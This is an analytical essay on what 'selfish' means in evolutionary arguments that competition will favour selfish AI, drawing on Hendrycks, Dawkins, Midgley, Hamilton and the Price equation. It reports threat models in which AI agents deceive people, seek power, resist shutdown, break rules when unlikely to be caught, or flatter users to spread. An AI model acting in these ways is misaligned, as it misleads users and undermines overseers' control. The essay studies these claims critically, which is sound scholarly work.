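# What "selfish" means in Darwinian arguments about AI

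## The argument that competition favors selfish AI

Darwinian arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that competition among AI systems works like natural selection and will therefore favor selfish systems. In the best-known version, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety predicts that companies and armed forces will copy whichever AI agents serve them best against their rivals, and that those agents will tend to deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown. An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world with little supervision.

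Hendrycks argues that AI is acquiring an evolutionary history of its own through market competition and military rivalry. He is responding to a common reason for optimism about AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) describes optimists who see no reason to expect such AI to share the human appetite for dominance, because that appetite came from natural selection, whereas engineers build AI on purpose. In a related argument published in PNAS in April 2026, researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research and two other institutions warned that selection for cognitive capacity may erode human control over AI systems that can evolve. How much any such argument proves depends heavily on what "selfish" means in it.

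### The three conditions for natural selection

These arguments need only a minimal sense of natural selection, which is change in a population that meets three conditions. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions in 1970, and Hendrycks adopts them under the names variation, retention and differential fitness. Variation means that individuals differ in their traits, retention means that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones, and differential fitness means that some variants spread at a higher rate than others. The conditions don't require genes or living things, so Hendrycks can apply them to languages, musical genres and car designs as well as to organisms.

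AI models meet the conditions fairly literally. Developers often take an existing model and train it further for a narrower purpose, which is called fine-tuning, so one model can have many descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The families vary widely in size and structure, and models within a family have more traits in common than models from different families, which is evidence of both variation and retention. Unlike the offspring of an asexual organism, two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, because the changes are fast and directed.

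Retention requires only that the next version of an AI resemble the last, so nobody has to copy a model's files. Hendrycks also counts cases in which developers train a new model from scratch but reuse a successful older model's architecture, data or training environment, and cases in which one AI learns by imitating another.

Models have differential fitness because developers keep some in service and build on them, and drop others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole lines of trained models as the things that evolve. On that account, selection operates when lines that do better in deployment are more likely to be used as the base for further training.

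Fitness in biology is, roughly, success in leaving descendants. Hendrycks defines the fitness of an AI system as its degree of propagation, which in practice means how far people retain, deploy and imitate the system or its design. A model can therefore be very fit without being good. Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows how broad this definition is. Microsoft's Internet Explorer long had an advantage because some websites required it and users could not remove it. Google's Chrome eventually displaced it, and Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design gained fitness even through a competitor's product.

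An appendix to Hendrycks's paper gives a stricter version of the conditions, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait Z evolves by natural selection if individuals differ in Z, if Z covaries with the quantity of information that individuals leave behind, partly because Z itself makes a difference to that quantity, and if the next generation can retain the variation. Hendrycks grounds this in the Price equation, a general description of how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

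$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is its fitness, a bar marks a population average, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The covariance term gives the change due to selection. A trait becomes more common when the individuals that have more of it also spread more. The other term gives the change that occurs during transmission, for instance when copying tends to alter a trait in one direction. The equation holds for any trait, including kindness. It does not show which traits will covary with fitness in a given environment, so that has to be determined by studying the environment.

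*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that illustrates the point. Each population had twenty agents, all running on the same large language model, the kind of AI that underlies chatbots. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tackled an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they lost nothing for errors but paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, each given a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

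In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market with token charges, agents ended up writing about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, though nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out less working got more sums wrong (the correlation between the two traits was 0.82), so selection for brevity also lowered accuracy. In a control condition, the researchers removed agents at random. Accuracy there ended at 67%, a change that was not statistically significant over ten runs. In the Price equation, random removal leaves no systematic covariance between trait and fitness, so any consistent drift in the control would come from the way the model rewords prompts. Accuracy in the market with token charges moved far in the opposite direction, which makes selection the natural explanation for the fall.

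None of the agents knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so they could not have been strategizing. The experiment was also very simple, with a single model, no trade or communication between agents, and market rules written by the researchers. It shows that selection can change how AI agents behave without any agent intending the change, and that the direction of the change depends on what the market charges for.

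### Two premises and a conclusion

Hendrycks builds the argument on two premises:

1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.

The conclusion is that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, though some versions of the argument are more confident than others. The 2023 paper states in one place that evolutionary forces "could" have this effect and in another that the outcome "seems likely". In the teaching slides for *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) writes that future agents "will have selfish tendencies". This is stronger than the premises allow, since he still claims in the slides only that selection *may* dominate.

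The premise about selfish behavior is based on examples from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs alike would leave fewer copies of itself and soon disappear. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and so avoid feeding their own young. Hendrycks accepts that selection can also produce cooperation, as it has in ants, but argues that AI development lacks the conditions that would extend such cooperation to humans.

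The three conditions aren't enough to establish the premise about dominance, because car designs also satisfy them and engineers still decide what a car does. Hendrycks treats it as certain that selection will act on AI systems, but leaves open how intense it will be. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if economic or international competition is fierce.

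Hendrycks expects competition to supply the selection pressure. In his speculative story, companies first let AI agents draft emails and check the results carefully. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. Later they give the agents open-ended tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back pay more for slower work and lose ground to competitors that delegate more.

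The same pressure applies to the constraints that developers give their agents. Hendrycks compares an agent told "never break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. If that makes money, its owner prospers and other firms adopt similar agents. A developer can't prevent this by building a scrupulous agent, because someone else can build a less scrupulous one.

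The stakes are higher in military competition. Hendrycks imagines commanders who put the risk of losing control of their AI systems at 10%, but who believe they will certainly lose a war if the enemy gives its systems autonomy and they do not. Commanders who regard defeat as the end of their country may well accept that risk. Competition thus pushes them toward losing control of AI even though nobody in the scenario wants that outcome.

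*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) looks for the same pattern in past events. Streaming and social media companies refine the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and drop those that don't, and platforms that refuse addictive formats lose influence. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 when it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. These cases are good evidence that competition changes what developers do, but weaker evidence that it makes AI selfish, because that also requires selfish traits to give a competitive edge. Customers will also pay for reliability, and Hendrycks grants that some economic incentives favor safety, though he judges that the demand for performance outweighs them.

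Hendrycks expects human influence over selection to shrink as AI systems help design their successors, though *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will at least initially decide which systems get computing resources. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), however, maintains that selection alone does not imply selfish AI.

Hendrycks argues that this process could be dangerous without any intention to harm. Many earlier accounts of AI risk begin with a training fault that gives a system the wrong goal, which it then pursues against human resistance. The evolutionary account does not depend on such a system. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow both, but the fluke has no malice toward the ant. Similarly, an AI that automates a task and leaves people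 jobless may, in Hendrycks's words, "not even be aware of what a human is". The damage comes from which systems companies keep and copy, so correcting the goals of a single system would not end it. Hendrycks does not rule out hostile intentions and thinks they would make the danger worse.

### What "selfish" could mean

If customers like an AI assistant's warm manner and keep paying for it, its developer may run more copies, base the next version on it, and retire a blunter model that sold badly. Other firms may then imitate the warmth. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar case, in which people copy charming AIs widely and then find them hard to remove.

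Whether this assistant is selfish depends on what "selfish" means. If a thing is selfish whenever its features help it spread at the expense of the alternatives, the assistant qualifies, because its warmth helped it do that. If selfishness requires harm to someone else, the most obvious candidates are the customers, who seem to have received what they paid for. If the warmth were instead flattery that kept customers paying for bad advice, they would be harmed, although the sales figures and the copying could be the same as before. In neither case can we tell whether the assistant wants anything for itself, or whether it would treat its own copies better than strangers. A critic of the developer might also call the assistant selfish because it enriches the firm at the public's expense, which is a complaint about whose interests it serves.

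The market experiment raises the same difficulty. Pilgrim and colleagues observe that agents which run cheaply while giving useless answers resemble selfish agents as Hendrycks describes them, and add that no agent was pursuing its own self-interest. Both remarks can be true, because they use different standards. Hendrycks mostly applies the word to behavior that increases an AI's propagation, often at others' expense, but readers bring other meanings to it, and at least five are worth keeping apart:

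- Replicator selfishness belongs to anything that gets copied, such as a gene, when it has effects that increase its own copying relative to rival versions, with no motive implied.
- Behavioral selfishness is conduct that raises the actor's fitness and lowers another's, whatever the actor wants.
- Lineage selfishness is conduct that favors copies, relatives or successors over outsiders, even at a cost to the individual actor.
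- An egoistic motive is a desire for one's own good or survival for its own sake, and not as a means to something else.
- Owner-serving conduct advances the interest of the person or firm that runs the AI at the expense of everyone else.

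## The selfish gene: spreading better than rival versions

The idea of replicator selfishness comes from *The Selfish Gene*, a 1976 book by the zoologist Richard Dawkins that described evolution from the point of view of genes. Dawkins wanted to explain why animals sometimes help one another even when it harms their own chances of surviving or reproducing, a trait that natural selection might seem bound to remove. He argued that selection ultimately works on genes, and that a gene can spread by making its carrier behave generously.

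### Dawkins's definitions

The book defines selfishness by its effects, regardless of motive. An entity is altruistic if it behaves in a way that raises another such entity's welfare at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the reverse. Welfare means chances of survival, and even a small effect on those chances counts. Dawkins's *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) gives the hypothetical example of an oak tree that grows fewer leaves than would be best for it, sparing the saplings around it from harmful shade. A biologist might call the tree altruistic, although it has no emotions and cannot calculate. Selection might favor growing fewer leaves if the saplings were the tree's close relatives.

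A gene's rivals are its alleles, the alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. A gene is selfish in this sense when its effects increase the number of its surviving copies relative to those alleles. A lion's gene can therefore be selfish whether the lion treats other lions selfishly or generously.

Dawkins settled on the gene after rejecting two other candidates. Many naturalists had explained self-sacrifice as serving the group or the species. Dawkins objected that competition inside a group usually undoes whatever is good for the group. In one of the book's examples, birds carry dangerous ticks and need one another's help to remove them from the tops of their heads. If every bird groomed all the others, the population would benefit. But a bird that accepts grooming and never returns it has more time to feed and breed, so its descendants take over, even if the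 ticks then wipe out the population.

The other candidate was the individual organism, which most biologists preferred. Dawkins thought this answer was correct if stated carefully, but easy to misunderstand, because what matters is how well an individual passes on copies of its genes, including the copies in its relatives. He found it simpler to talk about the genes directly.

### Genes and the bodies that carry them

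Dawkins used "replicator" to mean anything that copies itself, or that other things copy, with occasional errors that later copies inherit. Genes qualify because copies of a gene can persist for millions of years, but an animal doesn't, because sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes in every generation. Dawkins called bodies "survival machines" that carry genes, protect them and pass them on.

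The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1978) pointed out in *The Law of the Jungle* that no physical piece of DNA is immortal on this account, since each one perishes with its cell. Only the line of copies survives. A gene can therefore spread through an act that destroys the body it sits in, if the act saves enough copies in other bodies.

Dawkins argues that maternal care becomes common because genes that make mothers look after their young tend to survive in the bodies of those young, while genes that make mothers neglect their young tend to end up in dead infants. This explanation doesn't require the mother to be calculating or insincere.

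A gene can spread by leading its carrier to sacrifice herself. Suppose that a rare gene leads a mother to die saving three of her offspring. Each has a one-in-two chance of having inherited the gene, so on average her death destroys one copy and saves one and a half. If she would have had no more young, her sacrifice leaves more copies of the gene than letting the offspring die would have. A selfish gene can therefore produce an animal that is altruistic under the same definition. The biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this kind of reasoning into a general rule for when selection favors helping relatives. Mackie notes that it also applies to the social insects, whose whole lives are a system of communal service.

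### A weak reading and a strong one

People use "selfish gene" in a weak sense and a much stronger one. In the weak sense, every gene that spreads because of its effects is selfish, including genes for good eyesight and maternal care. In the strong sense, a selfish gene is one that spreads while harming the genome that carries it.

The weak reading is close to true by definition. Dawkins defines a gene as any stretch of chromosome that can last for enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection, and he remarks that with this definition he "cannot help being right". Mackie accepted that this makes it practically a tautology to call the gene the basic unit of selection, but he saw a factual discovery behind it. When animals form eggs and sperm, paired chromosomes exchange sections, so offspring can inherit those sections separately. Over the long run, selection therefore favors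 or eliminates small pieces of chromosome, which biologists had to discover and which could have been otherwise.

The strong reading applies to far fewer genes. An animal with two different versions of a gene normally passes each to about half its offspring. Segregation distorters are genes that get passed to more than half. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, males with one copy of a distorter called SD typically pass it to 95% or more of their offspring, because it disables the developing sperm that carry the rival chromosome. House mice have a comparable set of linked genes, the *t* haplotype, which males with one copy often pass to more than 90% of their young. Mice that inherit two copies commonly die before birth, and males that survive are sterile.

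A short calculation shows how much harm a distorter can do and still spread. Suppose that animals with one copy have 1 − *s* times as many offspring as other animals, so that *s* measures the harm. Males with one copy pass it to a proportion *k* of their offspring, and females pass it to the usual half. While the distorter is rare, almost every carrier has just one copy. In a population of steady size, the number of carriers then multiplies in each generation by

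$$(1-s)\left(k+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Under ordinary inheritance, *k* is 0.5 and the second factor is 1, so a gene that does any harm declines. If *k* is 0.95, the second factor is 1.45, and the gene spreads even if its carriers have 30% fewer offspring.

Two papers in the same issue of *Nature* in April 1980 applied the word "selfish" to DNA that does nothing for the organism. In *Selfish genes, the phenotype paradigm and genome evolution*, Doolittle and Sapienza (1980) observed that DNA can evolve inside cells, where sequences replicate and mutate, as well as through its effects on bodies (passage reprinted in The Finch and Pea, *Quote of the day*, 2012). A sequence that is good at making extra copies of itself within the genome can accumulate there without benefiting the organism. In *Selfish DNA*, Orgel and Crick (1980) thought it plausible that most of the comparatively nonspecific DNA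 of higher organisms came from sequences that spread this way, with little or no effect on the body.

Such DNA is a milder case than a distorter. In its pure form it burdens the organism with little more than the work of copying it, so it can spread without helping its carrier, whereas a distorter can spread despite harming its carrier. The word "selfish" is informative in both cases. Someone who knew only what was good for the fly would never predict that SD would spread, but could easily predict the spread of a gene for better eyesight.

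### The dispute over the word

The argument about whether genes can be selfish took place in the journal *Philosophy*. Mackie began it in 1978 by asking whether nature is ruthlessly competitive or resembles the cooperative wolf pack in Rudyard Kipling's *The Second Jungle Book*. Using Dawkins's theory, he answered that it is neither, because evolution depends on the survival of lines of genes. This often produces selfish animals, since an animal's genes are more certain to be in its own body than in any other, but it can also produce animals that care for relatives and exchange favors.

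Mackie then drew a lesson for human morality from the grooming birds. Dawkins had called the birds that groom everyone "suckers", those that never return a favor "cheats", and those that refuse to help any bird that has cheated them "grudgers". Mackie compared suckers to Christian saints and remarked that a grudger "is rather like you and me". Because suckers allow cheats to prosper at the grudgers' expense, he thought the model seemed to support Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian ethics. He also warned against simply applying such models to human life.

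The philosopher Mary Midgley responded in *Gene-juggling* (1979) by attacking both Mackie and Dawkins. She argued that selfishness requires a self: "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous." She accused Dawkins of holding that human emotions are exclusively self-interested, a view close to psychological egoism, and of inventing selfish genes to support it when the facts of animal life did not.

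Midgley's more careful argument was about metaphor. She held that a scientific model is a metaphor pruned of the implications that don't apply. Biologists who speak of a mechanism in an organism, for example, don't imply that somebody invented it. Likewise, anyone who calls genes selfish has to give up every inference that depends on motives, and she thought Dawkins kept making one, from selfish genes to selfish people. She compared long-surviving genes to travelers who have each crossed a terrible desert. Some may have used up resources that would have saved others, but if they did so unknowingly, their survival is evidence of their strength and not of their character.

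Dawkins replied in October 1981, in an issue that also carried a response from Mackie, *Genes and Egoism*. He argued that he had redefined "selfish" for a technical purpose, as scientists often do with words, and that Midgley had read his claims as if he were using her definition. He asked why she did not also object to physicists who say that fundamental particles have charm. Under his definitions, he considered it literally true that animals are machines for preserving selfish genes. He also denied being an egoist about people and doubted that human emotional nature is fundamentally selfish.

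Dawkins was right about the definition. He said what he meant by "selfish" at the start of *The Selfish Gene*, and a definition in terms of effects still makes sense even if ordinary speakers use the word differently. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, a later defense, also finds no grounds for Midgley's view that the book's central message concerns emotions.

Dawkins also had the stronger argument about genetics. Midgley had objected that selection among genes would require a separate gene for each unit of behavior, whereas most traits depend on many genes acting together. Dawkins answered that a gene "for" a trait is only a gene that makes a difference to it, given all the others. He compared the genes to a recipe, in which changing one word can change the whole cake even though no word corresponds to a particular crumb. Selection needs only heritable differences of that kind.

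But Midgley had found a real fault in *The Selfish Gene*. In its opening pages, Dawkins tells readers to teach generosity and altruism "because we are born selfish". His definition of "selfish" doesn't support that sentence, because selfish genes can build generous animals, as he himself insists. In his 1981 reply, Dawkins defended a nearby comparison between genes and Chicago gangsters, saying it was about genes and not people, but he did not address the sentence. In the book's thirtieth-anniversary edition (2006), he conceded that "born selfish" was misleading and asked readers to delete it mentally.

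Midgley was less fair to Mackie, who had said plainly that the question of conscious motives does not arise and that no simple argument leads from nature to morality. Still, names such as "saint" and "cheat" encourage readers to see human character in a model that contains only effects on survival, and Mackie's aside about Nietzsche shows how easily a careful philosopher can do the same. Midgley accepted evolution itself. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), she called natural selection much the best guide to the human constitution, and thought that Dawkins shared her wish for a more realistic view of humanity's place in the world.

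### Cocker spaniels and AI models

Cocker spaniel breeders like floppy ears and fluffy fur, so they breed from dogs that have them, and the genes responsible become more common. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich call it "gratuitous" to describe these genes as cunning manipulators that trick breeders into copying them. The description is not strictly wrong, but it adds nothing, because the breeders' taste already explains why the ears and the fur spread.

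On the weak reading, "selfish" means only that something spreads better than rival versions. An AI model that a company copies because it helps customers with their work is then just as selfish as one that spreads by deceiving them, so being selfish in this sense is no reason to expect deception.

The strong reading would distinguish between cases, but it requires an AI counterpart to the segregation distorter, a component that spreads while making the systems that contain it worse. A hypothetical example is a passage of text that AI agents keep copying into one another's instructions even though it slows their work. Ordinary commercial success is not evidence of such a component.

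Boudry and Friederich find talk of selfish replicators useful mainly where no intelligent agent does the selecting, which includes most of biology and parts of human culture. Dawkins coined the word "meme" for units of culture, such as tunes and ideas, that spread by imitation. When people copy memes without much thought, asking what helps a meme spread can explain habits that do people no good, such as superstitions and addictions. Mackie's example was belief in hellfire, which may spread because it takes hold of minds easily and not because it benefits anyone. Boudry and Friederich argue that once people begin to direct their traditions deliberately, it is more useful to look at human intentions and institutions.

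Midgley had made a blunter version of this complaint in 1979. She wrote that if dances are selfish memes, students of dance should apparently stop asking which human tastes and needs a dance satisfies and ask only what it does for itself. Explaining an AI assistant's popularity purely by how well it spreads would be a similar mistake, because it would leave out what customers use the assistant for.

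The best case for keeping the gene's-eye view is that it directs attention to what people copy, which may differ from what anyone intended. Suppose users give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, and a developer trains its next model on those ratings. The developer wanted helpful answers and the users wanted good advice, but the next model flatters more. Flattery fits the definition of replicator selfishness well here, because it spreads through its effect on users.

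This case suggests a qualification to Boudry and Friederich's view. Even though the developer is an intelligent agent and does the selecting, it is still useful to ask what helps flattery spread, because people can choose deliberately and still judge by signs that don't track what they want. Boudry and Friederich can accept this because they treat domestication as a matter of degree. On their view, developers who measure the wrong thing have domesticated their models less completely than they think.

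Even so, the benefit comes from tracking what gets copied, and the word "selfish" adds little. A breeder who picks the puppy with the sweetest face also copies its other genes, perhaps including one for a disease. The disease gene is a passenger, because its effects did nothing to get the puppy chosen. The wrong answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' market with token charges were passengers too. Tracking what people copy reveals both passengers and features that promote their own copying, but only the latter are selfish in the gene's-eye sense.

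Readers may also take "selfish" as a claim about motives or feelings when it describes an AI, a risk that doesn't arise with genes. Dawkins wrote that if he ever spoke of a "selfish elephant" he would have to state "over and over again" whether he meant its behavior or its feelings, because elephants may well have emotions akin to human selfishness. He had felt safe using the word for genes because no sensible person credits them with feelings. An advanced AI agent is closer to the elephant, since it pursues goals and people already disagree about whether it wants anything. Hendrycks first uses "selfishness" to sum up the traits of the agents "most effective at propagating themselves", but he also says that selfish agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. Success at propagation makes an agent selfish on the weak reading, but it doesn't determine what the agent is motivated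 to do.

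## Selfish behavior: gaining at another's cost

One version of a gene can replace another without harming anything except the rival version. Biologists who study how animals treat one another use a stricter definition of selfishness, under which the actor gains and someone else is worse off. This sense is closer to what people fear from AI, but it is harder to establish because it requires evidence that a system harms someone else, not only that it spreads.

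### Four kinds of social behavior

The definition goes back to W. D. Hamilton, who in 1964 classified social behavior by its effects on two parties, the actor and the recipient. Each can gain or lose, which gives four combinations. Hamilton named selfishness and altruism that year and spite in 1970. In *Social semantics* (2007), West, Griffin and Gardner proposed "mutual benefit" for the remaining combination, which other biologists had called cooperation, helping or mutualism.

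| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish by this standard, because he gains offspring and the other male loses them. A gazelle that shrieks when it spots a lion warns the herd but draws attention to itself, so the shriek is altruistic if no benefit to the gazelle ever makes up for the risk. An animal that harms another and ends up worse off itself is spiteful. *Altruism* (Foster, 2008) also includes in the bottom row actors whose own fitness doesn't change.

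The same act can be selfish, altruistic or spiteful, depending on its effects. West and colleagues give the example of punishment, which is selfish if it benefits the punisher by making members of its group more cooperative. Punishment can be altruistic if the punisher's relatives benefit, and spiteful if it weakens individuals that compete with those relatives.

Gains and losses here mean changes in direct fitness, roughly the number of an individual's own offspring that survive to adulthood. Dawkins instead counted chances of survival, and the two measures can classify the same act differently. A mother who dies saving her last three young is altruistic by Dawkins's definition. By Hamilton's measure, her act is mutually beneficial because she has three more surviving offspring than she otherwise would.

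### Help that pays the helper

Biologists count these effects over a whole lifetime and therefore classify much apparent altruism as mutual benefit. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. A bat that shares loses part of a meal, but it gains over its lifetime if the others feed it on a later night when it would have starved.

The biologist Robert Trivers called such exchanges "reciprocal altruism" in 1971. West and colleagues point out that they aren't altruistic in Hamilton's sense, because an individual that never makes the short-term sacrifice never gets the long-term benefit. Hamilton also thought the term was a misnomer.

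The distinction matters for AI because help that also benefits the helper can survive competition. Suppose an AI shopping assistant warns customers against expensive products they don't need. Its developer loses commissions at first, but customers come to trust the assistant and recommend it to others, so more copies are used. The assistant's honesty is then mutually beneficial, and selection favors it.

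Hendrycks argues that altruistic AIs will lose to selfish ones. Even if he is right, AIs that spread because they benefit people could still win. He accepts that selfish agents often cooperate when it serves them, but expects this to stop protecting people once AIs are far more capable than any human. He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer in return. The comparison applies only if AIs are by then choosing their own partners. As long as customers decide which AIs to keep, an AI's fitness depends on satisfying them, regardless of what they can offer it.

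Whether behavior that benefits both sides spreads can depend on the size of the population. West and colleagues describe two individuals, each with a starting fitness of 1. One gives up *x* to produce a benefit of 3*x*, which they share equally. The helper ends up with 1 + *x*/2 and its partner with 1 + 3*x*/2. Some theorists call the helper "weakly altruistic" because it does worse than its partner. West and colleagues object that it still does better than if it had not helped. In a large population where most individuals stay at 1, the trait can spread.

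But if those two individuals were the entire population, selection would favor the partner over the helper, even though helping raised the helper's own fitness. A market with only a few AI developers may be closer to this case. A developer that pays for safety research and publishes it might benefit from the result but fall behind a competitor that used the research for free.

Lifetime effects are also hard to measure. A bird that helps raise another pair's chicks may later become the dominant breeder in the group, or survive longer because the group is larger. A biologist who watched it for one season could easily mistake mutual benefit for altruism. The problem is worse with AI because a model's descendants may include systems that other developers build years later by imitating it.

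### Fitness and welfare

Hamilton's table works well for lions because they belong to one population, and one male's gain and another's loss are both measured in offspring. Both affect which genes become more common. Biologists also apply the table across species. West and colleagues describe two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste as a case of mutual benefit. The two species don't compete for places in a single population, but the benefit to each is still measured by its reproduction.

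There is no such common measure when an AI affects a person. Hendrycks defines an AI's fitness as how far it propagates. People want to protect their welfare, their income or their control over their lives. They have biological fitness too, but it is a poor measure of any of these. If a worker loses her job to an AI and uses the time to have another child, her fitness rises. Strictly applied, Hamilton's table would count her as a beneficiary even if she were poor and miserable.

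Hendrycks acknowledges the difference in an appendix, where he writes that "selfishness" and "altruism" in his paper refer to the propagation of information, not to wellbeing. He also argues that unrestrained evolution would be bad for AIs themselves, because arms races waste resources and can leave every side worse off. But the harms to people in his examples are mostly harms to their welfare or freedom. In a later paper, Hendrycks and colleagues use yet another measure when they describe selfish traits as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans".

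The table can also mix the two measures, using copying for the AI and welfare for the person. This version captures a real concern, since Hendrycks notes that an AI can become more popular by being useful to its user or by only appearing useful. The useful AI provides mutual benefit, while the one that only appears useful is selfish if its users end up worse off. An AI would be altruistic if it reported a dangerous fault in itself and was withdrawn as a result, and spiteful if it gave patients such harmful advice that its developer withdrew it.

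The mixed table describes these cases well enough, but it doesn't show how the two columns are connected. A lion that kills cubs gains through the other male's loss. Harm to a person doesn't produce more copies of an AI unless something connects the two, such as a buyer who saves money when the AI cuts corners. Lions and cuckoos show that selection can favor harming others, but not whether such a connection exists in a market for AI.

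### An AI that takes a job

Job automation is Hendrycks's plainest example of the mixed usage. He writes that when an AI automates a task and leaves a person jobless, this is "often" selfish behavior. The word "often" is missing from his appendix and from the later paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, where AIs that put many people out of work "have engaged in selfish behavior".

Suppose an insurance company pays a clerk $50,000 a year to process claims. It replaces her with an AI service that does the work equally well for $10,000 a year.

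| Party | Immediate effect | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | One more deployment | Copying |
| AI developer | $10,000 a year in revenue | Money |
| Insurance company | $40,000 a year in savings | Money |
| Clerk | $50,000 a year in lost wages, until she finds other work | Money and welfare |

The model gains copies and the clerk loses wages. Those wages go to the two companies, and customers may eventually get some of the money through lower prices. The model receives none of it, so the objection that somebody is getting rich at her expense applies to the companies.

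It is also unclear whether the AI is the actor. The insurance company decided to replace the clerk, and Hendrycks acknowledges that AIs do not directly and solely cause many of his examples of selfishness. He also imagines an AI manager that itself decides to lay off thousands of workers and regards this as merely efficient. Its behavior would be selfish in Hamilton's sense only if the layoffs also increased its own fitness, perhaps because other companies noticed the savings and bought the same system.

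The standard is very broad if it requires only that one party spread and another lose work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare companies that refuse to adopt AI with a clothing company that insists on manual looms. The same standard would make the industrial loom selfish toward weavers, and a job applicant selfish toward anyone else who wanted the position. Biologists apply Hamilton's categories to bacteria, so selfishness in his sense doesn't require agency. Hendrycks therefore couldn't exclude looms by replying that they aren't agents, a distinction he draws when explaining why most things that evolve are less dangerous than AI.

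West and colleagues address a similar problem about benefits. An elephant produces dung to get rid of waste, and dung beetles use the dung. Both animals gain, but it would be odd to say that the elephant is cooperating with the beetles. West and colleagues therefore reserve "cooperation" for behavior that selection favors at least partly because it benefits the recipient.

A parallel rule for selfishness would separate AIs that spread because they harm people from those that do harm as a side effect. An AI that kept customers by making it difficult for them to retrieve their own records would belong to the first group. The claims-processing AI is harder to place. The company buys it mainly to stop paying the clerk's wages, but it would save just as much if she found a better job the next day. Her lost wages are therefore part of why the AI spreads, but any lasting hardship is a side effect.

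The AI and the clerk can be put in a single population with a single measure of success. *Price's equation made clear* (Andy Gardner, 2020) explains that any account of selection must specify the units that selection acts on, the population they belong to, the trait in question and the measure of success. Usually the units are organisms and success means reproduction, but the mathematics also applies outside biology. The population could therefore be all workers, human and artificial, with success measured by how many tasks each performs. Hendrycks may have something like this in mind when he calls automation an indicator of natural selection favoring AIs over humans.

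On this reading, the AI gains exactly the tasks that the clerk loses, so Hamilton's table applies. But tasks are a poor measure of harm, because a clerk who retires early on a generous pension loses as many tasks as one who can no longer pay her rent. The reading implies that AIs are displacing people, but it doesn't show how much those people suffer.

The underlying worry is still reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mass unemployment could make people dependent on the owners of AI systems, and that a society which delegates nearly all its work may forget how to look after itself. These claims concern income and control, and they would be just as serious if nobody called the AIs selfish. In the most extreme case that Hendrycks considers, AIs reduce humanity's fitness to zero. People would then lose welfare and control too, so it would not matter which of the three we used to measure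 gains and losses. In less extreme cases it does matter, because an AI can gain by one measure while people gain by another.

### When selection increases harm

Once we have chosen a measure of harm, we can ask whether selection makes AIs more harmful. The Price equation gives a precise way to put the question. Suppose that copying is perfect, so each copy does exactly as much harm as the original. The term for changes during transmission is then zero. As *The Price Equation Program* explains, the covariance between fitness and the trait accounts for the entire change:

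$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is the harm a model does to outsiders and *w* is the number of copies it leaves. Dividing by average fitness accounts for growth or decline in the number of models. Gardner leaves out the division because he measures each individual's fitness relative to the average, so the average is 1.

In a hypothetical example, three equally common models impose harms of 0, 1 and 2 on outsiders, an average of 1. Each market in the table produces six copies of these models, but in different proportions.

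| Market | Copies of the model with harm 0 | Copies of the model with harm 1 | Copies of the model with harm 2 | Covariance | New average harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Buyers penalize harm | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| Harm makes no difference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm pays | 1 | 2 | 3 | +2/3 | 4/3 |

If buyers penalize harm, each extra unit of harm reduces a model's copies by one. The covariance is −2/3 and the average number of copies is 2, so average harm falls by 1/3, from 1 to 2/3. Adding up the harm directly gives the same result. Three copies do no harm, two do one unit each and one does two units, for a total of four units among six copies. If more harmful models get more copies instead, the copy numbers are reversed and average harm rises to 4/3.

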